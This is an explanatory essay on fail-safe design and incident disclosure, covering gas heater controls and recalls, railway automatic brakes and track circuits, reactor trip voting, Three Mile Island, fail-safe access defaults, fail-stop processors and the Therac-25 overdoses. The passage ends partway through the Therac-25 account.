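# Fail-safe design and incident disclosure in complex automated systems

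## What it means to fail safely and to fail visibly

Fail-safe design means building a machine or computer system so that, when part of it breaks, it ends up in a condition that does little or no harm. Incident disclosure means telling others what broke so that they can look for the same weakness in their own equipment. Railway engineers worked on fail-safe design in the nineteenth century, with train brakes that apply themselves when air pressure drops. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power, internet services and financial markets have since developed their own versions. In 2026 the same questions arose about AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act towards a goal.

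The vocabulary varies between fields, but a household gas heater can explain most of it. In this heater, a spring pushes the gas valve shut, and an electric coil holds it open while current flows. A controller supplies that current only while a sensor next to the burner signals a flame, except for a few seconds during ignition. The controller also switches on a red warning lamp if it detects a problem.

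### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a cracked seal, a bad line of code or a wrong setting. An error is the part of the system's state that the fault makes incorrect. A failure is the event when the service the user receives stops being correct.

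Suppose the heater's flame sensor has stuck at "lit". This is a fault, but it has no effect while the burner is lit, because the signal happens to be true. Somebody watching the heater would see nothing odd. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. Then a draught blows out the flame. The controller still has "flame present" in its memory, and this false value is the error. It keeps the valve open, and the heater fails when unburnt gas flows into the room.

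The distinction between fault and failure matters because most safeguards act after a fault occurs and before it causes a failure. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The stuck signal is a failure of the sensor, whose only service is to tell lit from unlit, but it is a component fault within the heater. The escaping gas is a failure of the heater and a fault within the house. Each system's failure thus becomes a fault in the larger system that contains it.

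### Three faults in one heater

If an electric coil holds a gas heater's valve open, a power cut releases the valve and a spring closes it. The gas stops without anyone having to notice or act. The closed valve is the heater's safe state, a condition it can enter after a fault and in which it does little or no harm. A heater that reaches this state unaided is fail-safe against loss of power. A lift brake that clamps on when the electricity goes off works the same way.

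What counts as a safe state depends on the surroundings. A closed gas valve is harmless in a living room in April but much less safe in a hospital in January, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent state. Where stopping is itself dangerous, engineers aim for a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a fault, as a twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine. Avižienis and colleagues note that aerospace specifications combine these requirements in sequence. For example, "FO/FO/FS" requires a system to keep operating after each of the first two faults and reach a safe state after the third.

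Fail-stop is a narrower term, for a computer that detectably halts on an error instead of giving wrong output. For example, a cash machine may shut down and display "out of service" when its count of banknotes does not add up. A fail-stop system is not necessarily fail-safe, though people sometimes treat the terms as synonyms. If the heater's controller halts and its output goes dead, current to the coil stops and the spring shuts the heater off, so halting is safe. The same halt could be fatal in an aircraft with only one flight computer.

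If the sensor sticks at "lit", the spring doesn't help, because the power is on and the controller is responding correctly to the signal it receives. *Redundant Flame Safety* (Yates, 2026) describes how this fault can occur in the ultraviolet sensors common on industrial burners. These sensors use a gas-filled tube that conducts electricity when ultraviolet light from the flame strikes it. A sharp change of temperature or a knock, perhaps from a drop of only two inches, can damage the tube's seal and contaminate the gas. The tube can then conduct with no flame in front of it.

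The usual defence is a check before every start. The burner is off then, so a "lit" signal must be false, and the control keeps the gas valve closed. A fault that could have been dangerous only stops the heater from starting. But some burners run for weeks between starts. According to the trade magazine Engineered Systems, burners that fire for more than 24 hours without a shutdown need sensors that check themselves, and even a daily check leaves a long time for fuel to build up. Older self-checking sensors have a shutter that periodically blocks the tube's view of the flame. If the signal continues while the view is blocked, the tube is faulty. Yates, whose company sells a shutterless alternative, is critical of using shutters so close to the heat. The alternative has two tubes, powered alternately so that neither responds to the other's glow, and the burner keeps running with one if the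 other sticks.

The third fault is a burned-out bulb in the warning lamp. The gas still shuts off when it should, and the house stays warm, but the lamp can no longer alert the owner to the next problem because it stays dark whether or not anything is wrong. Engineers commonly call this a silent failure. It is the opposite of failing visibly, which means failing so that operators can promptly tell that something is wrong and what it is. A freezer that thaws while its owner is on holiday and refreezes before the owner returns has also failed silently. Avižienis and colleagues call such failures "unsignaled" and reserve "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all.

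Any alarm can fail by sounding when nothing has happened or by staying quiet when something has. The designer has some control over which. If a warning lamp is lit during normal operation and goes dark when there is a problem, a burnt-out bulb causes a false alarm, which is annoying but prompts someone to replace the bulb. Cars instead light all the dashboard warnings briefly when the driver turns the key, so that the driver can see if one isn't working.

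Backups make failures harder to see. A heater with one dead flame sensor and one good one behaves just like a heater with two good ones. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the spare parts meant to give protection. If one tube of the twin-tube sensor sticks during a long run, the burner continues safely on the other, and the start check would not catch the bad tube until the next start. On a burner that seldom stops, that could take a long time, unless something else reveals the loss.

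### Safe against which faults?

Whether the heater is fail-safe depends on the fault. It is fail-safe against a power cut, but it needs the additional check to protect against a stuck sensor, and even then the fault can go undetected until the check next runs. Avižienis and colleagues make the general point that the faults a system can tolerate depend on the faults its designers assumed, and protection falls short wherever those differ from the faults that occur.

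Standards for burner controls therefore go through faults one at a time. The previous edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's burner control standard, *Automatic electrical controls* (2021), includes a table of the ways electrical and electronic components can fail. The current edition, *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), has a clause on assessing faults in electronic circuits. An older European standard, *Automatic gas burner control systems for gas burners and gas burning appliances* (2003), since withdrawn, had separate clauses for a first fault, a second fault, and faults that appear after the control has shut the burner down. It also treated burners that run permanently separately from those that stop and start, a distinction that matters for the stuck sensor.

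Designers still miss some faults. *Explosion Hazard Results In Repair Program For 600,000 LP Gas Water Heaters* (US Consumer Product Safety Commission [CPSC], 1980) describes propane heaters with White-Rodgers thermostats, which had a safety valve to cut off the gas. Typically, it appeared, damage to a control knob over the years left the valve stuck open. Propane is heavier than air and collects near the floor, where a spark can ignite it. The commission counted 23 explosions between 1968 and 1980, with five deaths and 16 serious injuries. A later recall notice (CPSC, 2004) covered about 425,000 Robertshaw valves that could stick open when the pilot light went out. Robertshaw had received three reports of flash fires.

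A valve that closes without power gives no protection if something mechanical holds it open. The White-Rodgers diagnosis came from the manufacturer, so it deserves some caution. Commissioner Edith Barksdale Sloan dissented from the settlement because the commission had accepted the damaged-knob explanation without seeing the supporting engineering data. If that explanation was wrong, the new knobs may have protected against the wrong fault.

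### Safety is not reliability

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as the continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. They list safety and availability (readiness to give service) among the properties that can conflict. A heater that never lights is safe but useless. One that has lit every morning for twenty years is reliable, but it may kill the household with carbon monoxide if a bird's nest has blocked its flue.

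Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software and safety for some four decades, argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that safety depends on the whole arrangement of device, people and place, so nobody can establish it by examining parts one by one. A gun that is safe to fire in an empty desert is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall, but it is no longer safe. She writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in the blog post *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." The post, written by someone with more than thirty years in the reliability business, accepts that an operation can be reliable and unsafe, or safe and unreliable, but maintains that the two are correlated. That seems right for something like a gas valve, which is safer if it sticks less often, but the correlation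 breaks down when every part works and the design is wrong.

Leveson holds that this is the normal case for software. She writes that of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has looked at, none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements; the requirements themselves were at fault. This is one expert's experience, her column gives no tally, and the claim depends partly on how broadly "complete" is defined. Still, it shows a limit of the heater example, in which all three problems begin with a broken part. Avižienis and colleagues also count a flawed specification as a fault, so their definition can include her cases.

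Shutting down too often can also make a system less safe, because users may disable the safeguard. If a heater cuts out every windy night, its owner will be tempted to bypass the cut-out. In a winter warning about gas valves, CPSC told consumers never to alter the reset control so that it stays down, because this disables the safety function.

### Five principles and how they depend on each other

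The practices engineers have built on these ideas follow five principles, each weaker without the others: fail safe, fail visibly, contain the fault, test outside production, and disclose.

Containment means keeping a small fault from growing. Yates notes that the American standard for industrial ovens and furnaces has long required redundant gas valves. With two valves in a row, either can stop the gas, so one jammed valve does no harm. They don't help against the stuck sensor, because the same false signal holds both open. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. A gas alarm that shuts the main supply would still work, since it responds to the gas itself. A built-in limit like this, which blocks or contains harm whatever caused it, is a guardrail.

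Without containment, even a fault that ends safely in one place can do damage in another. If the gas supply to a district fails on a freezing night, every gas heater closes its valve as designed. The residents then plug in electric heaters, the local transformer overloads and trips, and the neighbouring transformers take up its load until they trip as well. This is a cascading failure, in which the failure of one part overloads or breaks others in turn.

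Testing outside production means using a copy or simulation of the system, called a non-production environment, where mistakes cannot reach real users. For the heater, this could be a workshop bench with compressed air in the gas pipe, where engineers can jam the sensor on purpose and watch what the valve does. Leveson objects that a simulation covers only what its makers thought of. The bench must also be disconnected from the gas main, because otherwise a fault during the test could do real harm. In 2026, several tests of AI agents did reach real systems. Faults must also be visible during testing, since a test in which the fault leaves no trace will count as a pass.

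Disclosure extends the list of named faults beyond those that one company has experienced. It depends on visibility, because nobody can report a failure that nobody noticed. If a company keeps a failure to itself, the same failure can happen again at other companies or in its own older products.

The Unitrol 110, an early Robertshaw control for propane water heaters, is a grim example. To relight the pilot, the user pressed a button that opened the safety valve. An interlock, a mechanism that prevents dangerous combinations of actions, should have blocked the button when the dial was at "On", because pressing it in that position would also release gas from the unlit main burner. Customers complained that they could press it anyway. In 1957 the company strengthened the button and thickened one plate of the mechanism from 24 to 40 thousandths of an inch, but it did not recall the controls already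 sold. In July 1971, gas exploded in the basement of a Wisconsin cabin when a neighbour tried to relight a heater with one of the old controls, whose interlock was rusty and scratched. In *Cogswell v. Robertshaw Controls Company* (1979), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the finding that the defective control caused the explosion, despite the company's argument that a furnace valve had been leaking.

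Robertshaw notified the CPSC of a potential defect in 1974; the commission did not exist in 1957. By January 1981, according to CPSC's *Robertshaw Company Issues New Warning On Explosion Hazard* (1981), explosions of heaters with Unitrol controls sold between 1954 and 1957 had killed at least 48 people and severely burned 89. White-Rodgers first told the commission about its own explosions in February 1980, twelve years after they began, and paid $420,000 to settle the charge of late reporting without admitting a violation. CPSC also brought a complaint over a Honeywell valve made between 1958 and 1976, alleging that a worn knob could stick down and defeat the flame safety. We cannot know whether a public account of the Unitrol in 1957 would have changed the other firms' designs, but engineers at one company cannot learn from a thicker plate added in another company's factory if nobody tells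 them about it.

American law now requires more. CPSC tells companies to report within 24 hours of obtaining information that a product may be dangerously defective, even if nobody has been hurt, and allows about ten working days to investigate if a company is unsure. The duty can cover near misses, events that could readily have become incidents but did not, such as when someone smells gas, opens a window and shuts off the supply in time. However, the report goes to the commission, which generally may not publish it unless the company consents, the two sides settle, or the commission files a complaint or issues a formal safety finding. Until then, a competitor selling a product with the same weak knob may not learn of the problem.

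## Railways and reactors: building in a safe state, 1850s to 1979

On 12 June 1889 a Sunday school excursion train from Armagh, in the north of Ireland, to the seaside stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long hill. It had fifteen vehicles, and the engine could not restart them on a slope of 1 in 75. The railway clerk in charge, James Elliott, decided to split the train, take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. To do this, a porter acting as guard disconnected the brake pipe, which released the brakes. Only one hand brake, in the last carriage, and some stones the crew had put behind the wheels now held the rear ten vehicles. When the driver eased back a foot or so to get started, he bumped them. They crushed the stones and ran a mile and a half downhill, reaching about 40 miles an hour before they hit the next passenger train. Eighty people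 died and about 260 were injured.

Major-General C. S. Hutchinson investigated for the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways. His report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (1889), describes how he assembled a similar train on the same hill and bumped its rear ten vehicles in the same way. The hand brake alone held them. He concluded that on the day of the accident either the guard had not fully applied the brake, or one of the passengers crowded into his compartment had turned the handle the wrong way. He mostly blamed Elliott, who had ignored a company rule that a guard must stay in his van until he is sure that his brake will hold. But Hutchinson also found that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision.

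### A brake that applies itself

The excursion train had a simple vacuum brake. To slow down, the driver used a steam-powered device on the engine to suck air out of a pipe running the length of the train. Under each vehicle, the pipe was connected to one side of a piston in a cylinder, and the other side was open to the air. As the pressure in the pipe fell, the atmosphere pushed the piston in and pressed the brake blocks against the wheels. The brake therefore needed an engine and an unbroken pipe to work. If the pipe came apart, air rushed in, the pressure on the two sides of the piston evened out, and the brakes came off.

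In an automatic vacuum brake, the engine maintains a vacuum on both sides of every piston while the train is running, so nothing pushes on the brake blocks. The driver brakes by letting air into the pipe. A valve keeps this air from reaching the far side of the piston, where the vacuum remains, so atmospheric pressure drives the piston in and applies the brake. George Westinghouse's rival system used compressed air, with a tank on each vehicle that emptied into the brake cylinder when the pressure in the pipe dropped. In both designs, each vehicle carries what it needs to stop itself, and the intact pipe only holds the brake off. With either brake at Armagh, disconnecting the pipe would have applied the brakes on all ten vehicles, whatever happened to the hand brake.

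This design has drawbacks. A leaky pipe can stop a train that has nothing else wrong with it, and the stored air or vacuum leaks away over several hours, so a parked train still needs its hand brakes.

Parliament acted in eleven weeks, and the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, dated 30 August, let the Board of Trade order companies to fit all their passenger trains with continuous brakes, which work along the whole train. The brake had to come on by itself if anything interrupted its working, which is essentially what fail-safe means. It also had to be used regularly in daily operation, which dealt with dormant faults. A crew that uses a brake at every station soon finds out if it has stopped working, whereas an emergency brake might be broken for months before anyone notices. According to the railway historian Jack Simmons, serious accidents from inadequate braking ceased in Britain once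 the companies had complied.

The act also gave the Board power to order the use of the block system, which allows only one train at a time on each section of track, and the interlocking of signals with points, the movable rails that send a train one way or another.

### Signals that fall to danger

The line at Armagh had no block system, so staff kept trains apart by time. The second train left about 20 minutes after the excursion, and nobody at the station knew that the hill was blocked. Working without the block system was normal for the company, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. In a parliamentary question recorded in Hansard, the MP T. W. Russell put its block working at 23 miles out of 518. Hutchinson thought that under the block system the second train would still have been standing at Armagh. The runaway carriages would have slowed on the level track before the station and hit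 a stationary engine or the end of a siding, killing fewer people.

A block system depends on knowing that a section of track is empty. The American inventor William Robinson automated this check twice, and his first attempt failed. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) draws heavily on Robinson's own account, so its praise of his equipment deserves some skepticism, but he was frank about the early version. He installed that version at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. A train entering a section pressed a lever beside the track, which closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger. A second lever at the far end cleared the signal.

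Robinson then looked for weaknesses and found three. If a train broke in two, the front part cleared the signal on its way out while the rear part still stood on the line. A train that came in from a siding never touched the first lever. If a wire broke or the battery died, the signal stayed at "all clear" even when a train was on the line.

In 1872 Robinson replaced the levers with the rails. A battery at one end of an insulated section sends a weak current along one rail, through an electromagnet at the other end, and back along the other rail. While the current flows, the magnet keeps a switch, called a relay, closed, and the relay holds the signal at clear. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. The current takes this easier path, the magnet releases the switch, and a counterweight pulls the signal to danger. A flat battery or a broken wire also sets the signal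 to danger. If a train divides, the signal stays at danger as long as a pair of wheels from the rear half stands on the section. Robinson demonstrated the principle at a fair in Erie with the track under several inches of water.

The rest of the equipment has to follow the same principle. *Automatic Train Control Technology*, an appendix to a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes relays that drop open by gravity rather than by a spring, with contacts containing carbon so that they cannot weld shut. Engineers treated the chance of such a relay sticking in the "clear" position as zero. Drivers must also treat a dark signal as a stop signal, so a burnt-out green lamp delays a train without endangering it.

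Track circuits sometimes fail dangerously. Rust, sand or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, and then the current flows as if the train were not there. BART, the rapid transit system around San Francisco, added a backup. As *Automatic Train Control Technology* explains, computers kept a section marked as occupied until the track circuits detected the train two sections further on. BART did not rely on these stored records alone, which would have been risky. After a power cut, ordinary track circuits detect the trains again automatically, but a system that only stores their positions may have lost track of them all.

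Interlocking instead prevents the operator from choosing a dangerous setting. Railways had begun to gather the levers for points and signals in one place to save signalmen the walk, which made it easy to pull the wrong one. In 1859 Colonel William Yolland, a government inspector, refused to approve a junction at Willesden, in London, until its signals and points were interlocked. According to *Principles of Interlocking*, a technical history, the solution was to pass the signal rods through holes in plates attached to the point levers. Unless the points were set correctly, the holes did not line up and the signal could not move.

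Later machines used notched bars. At a simple junction with four signals and one set of points, pulling the lever that clears the main route locks the points in the straight position and the other three signals at danger. When the points are set for the branch, the main route's signal lever will not move. A good frame locks every conflicting lever in the first part of a lever's travel and releases others only in the last part, so that a signalman cannot have two conflicting levers half pulled at once.

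The interlocking in a lever frame cannot detect where trains are. In 1927 two trains collided head-on outside Hull Paragon station, in northern England, killing twelve people, on lines that had interlocking but no track circuits. A signalman had returned a signal to danger a moment too early. This unlocked a set of points that one of the trains had not yet reached, and a colleague moved them by pulling the wrong lever. A track circuit there could have kept the points locked until the train had passed.

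### The inspectors' published reports

Government inspectors had publicly recommended the remedies in the 1889 act for years before it passed, as part of one of the earliest systems of incident disclosure.

From 1840 British railway companies had to report accidents that caused injury. The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* let the government demand returns of serious accidents "whether attended with personal Injury or not", which extended reporting to near misses. The results went to Parliament. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways*, covering 1856, counted 281 people killed, including 27 passengers and 142 railway employees or contractors' workers.

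The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, set a penalty of up to £20 for each failure to report and allowed the Board to demand notice by telegraph immediately after an accident. Inspectors had to state the causes and circumstances, and under section 7 the Board "shall cause every such report to be made public". The Board did not need a company's consent to publish, unlike the American commission that handles faulty gas valves, so a railway manager in Cornwall could read how another company's train had crashed in Lancashire.

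Once a line was open, railway inspectors had no power to order changes. In 1867 eight people died at Walton Junction, where the company had left the layout unaltered since a fatal accident in 1862, despite an inspector's advice. Yolland, one of the inspectors, was so exasperated that he questioned the point of continuing the inquiries. His colleague Henry Tyler opposed compulsory powers because he thought responsibility for safety should lie clearly with the companies alone. That is a serious argument, since an inspector who dictates equipment shares the blame when it fails, but it is much weaker when a company repeatedly ignores a known danger.

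Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company* records that, a month after Armagh, the minister confirmed that Hutchinson had also investigated a collision on the same railway eleven years earlier. A train had come apart then too, and Hutchinson had told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented the accident. The company replied that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake, but it was still using that brake in 1889.

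Other companies also lacked suitable brakes. In an 1877 circular, the Board had urged all companies to choose one, and inspectors had recommended automatic brakes in their reports on many hundreds of accidents. Yet in June 1889, according to figures in Hansard that the minister accepted as practically correct, 18 per cent of rolling stock on English lines still had no continuous brake, and another 22 per cent had brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions. In Scotland, 40 per cent had no continuous brake.

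Publication alone was evidently not enough to get the brakes fitted, but it probably explains why Parliament could act so fast after Armagh, because the inspectors had already worked out what to require. Railway workers still received less attention than passengers. They made up half the dead in 1856, but the brake rules of 1889 covered passenger trains, and ministers had withdrawn an earlier version of the bill because its provisions on safer couplings for shunters were too contentious.

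### Dropping the rods

Nuclear engineers applied the logic of the automatic brake to reactors. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic mechanisms above the core hold up control rods that absorb neutrons. The rods stay up only while current flows through the magnets. In a rapid shutdown, called a trip or scram, circuit breakers cut the current. The rods fall into the core under their own weight in two or three seconds and stop the chain reaction. They also drop if the power fails or a cable is severed.

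Boiling water reactors insert their control rods from below, so gravity cannot pull them in. Instead, each rod has a supply of pressurized water behind valves that need power to stay shut. If the power fails, the valves open and the pressure drives the rod into the core. Designers also leave enough margin for the reactor to shut down even if its most effective rod jams outside the core.

After a reactor trips and the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel still produces heat, at around 6 per cent of full power immediately and roughly 1 per cent some hours later. In a large reactor that is enough to melt the core if cooling fails. Unlike a braked train, a tripped reactor is therefore safe only while water keeps flowing through it.

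### Two votes out of three

The magnets release the rods when a circuit cuts their current, but the circuit relies on sensors to detect danger. A sensor stuck at a normal reading would let the pressure climb unnoticed, just as a flame sensor stuck at "lit" keeps the gas on. Reactor designers therefore use several separate measuring channels. Commonly, three channels measure the same quantity, and the reactor trips if any two indicate danger.

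Suppose each channel has a probability *p* of 0.01 of failing to respond when it should. Two-out-of-three voting misses the trip if at least two channels fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003.

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two channels can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. Voting makes a missed trip about 34 times less likely than with a single channel.

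If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three together, such as a design error or a wrong calibration, that shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other failures are independent and have a probability of 0.009 per channel, so the same formula gives about 0.00024 for two or more channels failing this way. The total is about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure, and roughly 80 per cent of it comes from the shared cause.

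Voting also affects false trips. The table below assumes that each channel has a 0.01 probability of wrongly indicating danger at a given moment, independently of the other channels.

| Channels needed for a trip | Missed trip, independent failures | Missed trip, a tenth of failures shared | False trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.02 |
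| Both of two | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.0001 |
| Any one of three | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.03 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

With two channels, a designer can make either missed trips or false trips rare, but not both. Two-out-of-three voting keeps both rare and lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing without shutting the plant down.

With the shared cause of failure, tripping on any one channel of three prevents only about one missed trip in 4,000 demands and produces a hundred times as many false ones. If failures were independent, it would cut missed trips about 300-fold. A missed trip could wreck the reactor, while a false one mostly loses electricity output. But each false trip also heats and cools metal quickly and depends on pumps and valves that may fail, and operators who see many of them learn to distrust the alarm.

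Adding identical channels cannot bring the missed-trip probability below 0.001, because the shared cause disables them all. Copies of one computer program are the extreme case, since they all contain the same bugs. It helps more to make the channels different, for example by measuring temperature as well as pressure, using equipment from different manufacturers and running the cables through separate rooms. The figure of a tenth is illustrative, and real values are hard to estimate because shared failures are rare, but the result depends heavily on this fraction. If one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, the missed-trip probability would be about 0.0004.

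The value of *p* depends on how long faults stay hidden. If a channel develops a silent fault once in fifty years on average, and technicians test it once a year, each fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so *p* is 0.5/50, or 0.01. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.0008. But if the same technician adjusts all three channels on the same morning with the same faulty gauge, the test becomes a common cause of failure, so it is better to stagger the work.

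A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed how ordinary a common cause of failure can be. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks around some cables set fire to the foam sealant. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems, because cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. The operators managed to shut down both reactors and cool the more badly affected one with pumps meant for other purposes.

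### The light at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. About eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor automatically dropped its control rods into the core, as designed, and the chain reaction ended.

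The pressure fell, and a few seconds later the control system cut the current to the relief valve. The valve needed power to open and should have closed without it. But it had stuck, as the safety valves in the propane heaters did, and cooling water kept escaping.

A light on the control panel had gone out. It was lit only while current went to the solenoid, the electromagnet that opened the valve, so it showed the command and not the valve's position. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was closed. The light had been added as a remedy after the valve failed open during testing the year before, when the control room had no indication of the valve's position.

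Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, but the crew was used to high readings there because the valve had been leaking for some time. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main controls. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected vessel. That level was high even as the core was losing water, and they cut back the emergency supply for fear of overfilling the system. Two hours and twenty-two minutes passed before a newly arrived supervisor had another valve closed to stop the leak. About half the core melted, though little radioactive material escaped from the site.

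A similar failure had occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions when the accident happened. The sociologist Charles Perrow later concluded from the accident, more pessimistically, that some systems are bound to have such failures.

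Railway engineers had already encountered both of the light's defects. One was that it monitored the command rather than its result. Pulling a signalman's lever does not always move the points, because a rod can break or a stone can jam the blade. Railways therefore fitted detectors at the points themselves, so that the signal could not clear unless the blades had moved across.

The other defect was that an unlit light indicated safety. Even if the light had been wired to the valve's true position, a dead bulb would have given false reassurance, just as a dead battery made Robinson's first signal show "all clear". A better indicator has one lamp for open and another for closed, each with its own sensor on the valve. If both lamps are dark or both are lit, the operator knows that the indication is faulty and the valve needs checking by other means. The sensors should not share the wiring that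 carries the command, because a single fault could then both jam the valve and hide that it was jammed.

After the accident, American regulators required plants to indicate directly whether relief valves were open. Some plants used switches on the valve that detect whether its parts have moved. Others fitted acoustic sensors to the discharge pipe, which can detect a leak from the noise of escaping steam even if the valve appears to be closed.

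## Software failures and the limits of redundancy, 1975 to 1996

A relay that has worked for ten years can stick because its contacts have worn, but computer programs don't wear out. If a program gives a wrong answer today, the cause is a design fault that has been there since somebody wrote it but that no earlier input triggered.

In March 1983, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, treated the durability of software as good news in its safety analysis of the Therac-25, a new radiotherapy machine that relied heavily on a computer. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), AECL noted that software does not degrade through wear or copying, assumed that testing had reduced the programming errors, and left any remaining errors out of the analysis. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in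 100 billion without justification. The figure apparently covered only broken hardware.

Much of what protected trains and reactors is less effective against software faults. A monthly test catches a relay that has worn out since the last one, but repeating a test will not reveal a software bug that it missed the first time. Hardware tends to fail in a few known ways, so a designer can arrange for a cut wire to stop the train, whereas a faulty program can issue any command the machine accepts. Running spare copies of a program does not protect against its bugs, because every copy contains them.

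### Refuse unless someone has granted access

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the idea of a safe state to software. One of their design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so the program refuses every request unless a rule allows it. They credited the principle to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

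Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a computer system should refuse access unless permission has been given, partly because this makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people quickly detect, while a mistake in one that excludes people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed. Mistakes in keeping a list can have the same effects. If a hospital lists the staff who may open patients' files and a clerk forgets to add a new doctor, the doctor cannot open a file and phones to complain. If the hospital instead lists only the people who may not open files and the clerk forgets to add an employee who has just been dismissed, that person can still open them and nobody phones. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the designers of a large system will not have thought hard enough about every file, and refusal is the safer outcome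 for the ones they neglected.

The argument assumes that refusing access does no harm. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, points out that this holds when people want to read information but may not hold when they want to control a machine. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system. The controllers rebooted to restore the connection, failed, and kept rebooting until the heating shut down. People eventually fixed the problem by disconnecting the system by hand. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had also refused manual access. He also cites the fatal Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which anti-stall software, misled by faulty sensors, pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts.

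### Halting before the error spreads

The second response was to make the computer stop when it failed. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed a way to build fault-tolerant systems from fail-stop processors. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) specified that, besides halting in time, such a processor must let others detect that it has halted and must preserve the data it put into protected storage, so that another processor can pick up the work.

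No single real processor behaves like this, so Schneider built an approximation from several. To tolerate one failure, two processors run the same program, and three more each keep a copy of the stored data. To save a result, the first two processors each send it to all three storage processors, which accept it only if the two requests match. If the requests differ, or one is missing, the storage processors record a failure and order the pair to halt. If one stored copy later disagrees with the other two, a reader takes the majority value. In general, tolerating *k* failures takes *k* + 1 processors to run the program and 2*k* + 1 to store its data. Schneider stated that this is still an approximation, since enough simultaneous failures could disable all the error detection in any finite amount of hardware.

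The scheme catches a processor that goes wrong on its own. Schneider assumed that processors fail independently because they are separate machines. This is reasonable for a hardware fault such as a cracked circuit board, but the processors all run the same program. If that program contains a mistake, both processors compute the same wrong answer, the requests match, and the storage processors save it. Programs also do not always stop in time. In a controlled experiment on the Postgres database, 7 per cent of faults led it to write incorrect data to permanent storage before it halted.

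### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, either the target and filter for X-rays or magnets that spread the beam for electrons. In a third position, used with the beam off, a mirror and a light helped staff line up the patient. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron or alignment position, the patient would receive a concentrated beam.

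AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The company decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied largely on software checks. One programmer had written that software over several years, building on code for an older machine. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses.

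The best-understood accidents happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds.

Several parts of the program ran at the same time and shared data without proper coordination. One part had already read the "x" and begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout that time, but a coding mistake made it check only during the first of several delays, so it missed the change. Another part read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the electron position. Nothing in the software compared the two settings. The fault occurred only when the operator typed the correction quickly, before the magnets were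 set. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two activities happens first.

The screen now showed the right prescription, and the operator switched on the beam. Later simulations suggest that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads over a much larger area. The intense beam overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the console showed a dose of only 6 units out of 202.

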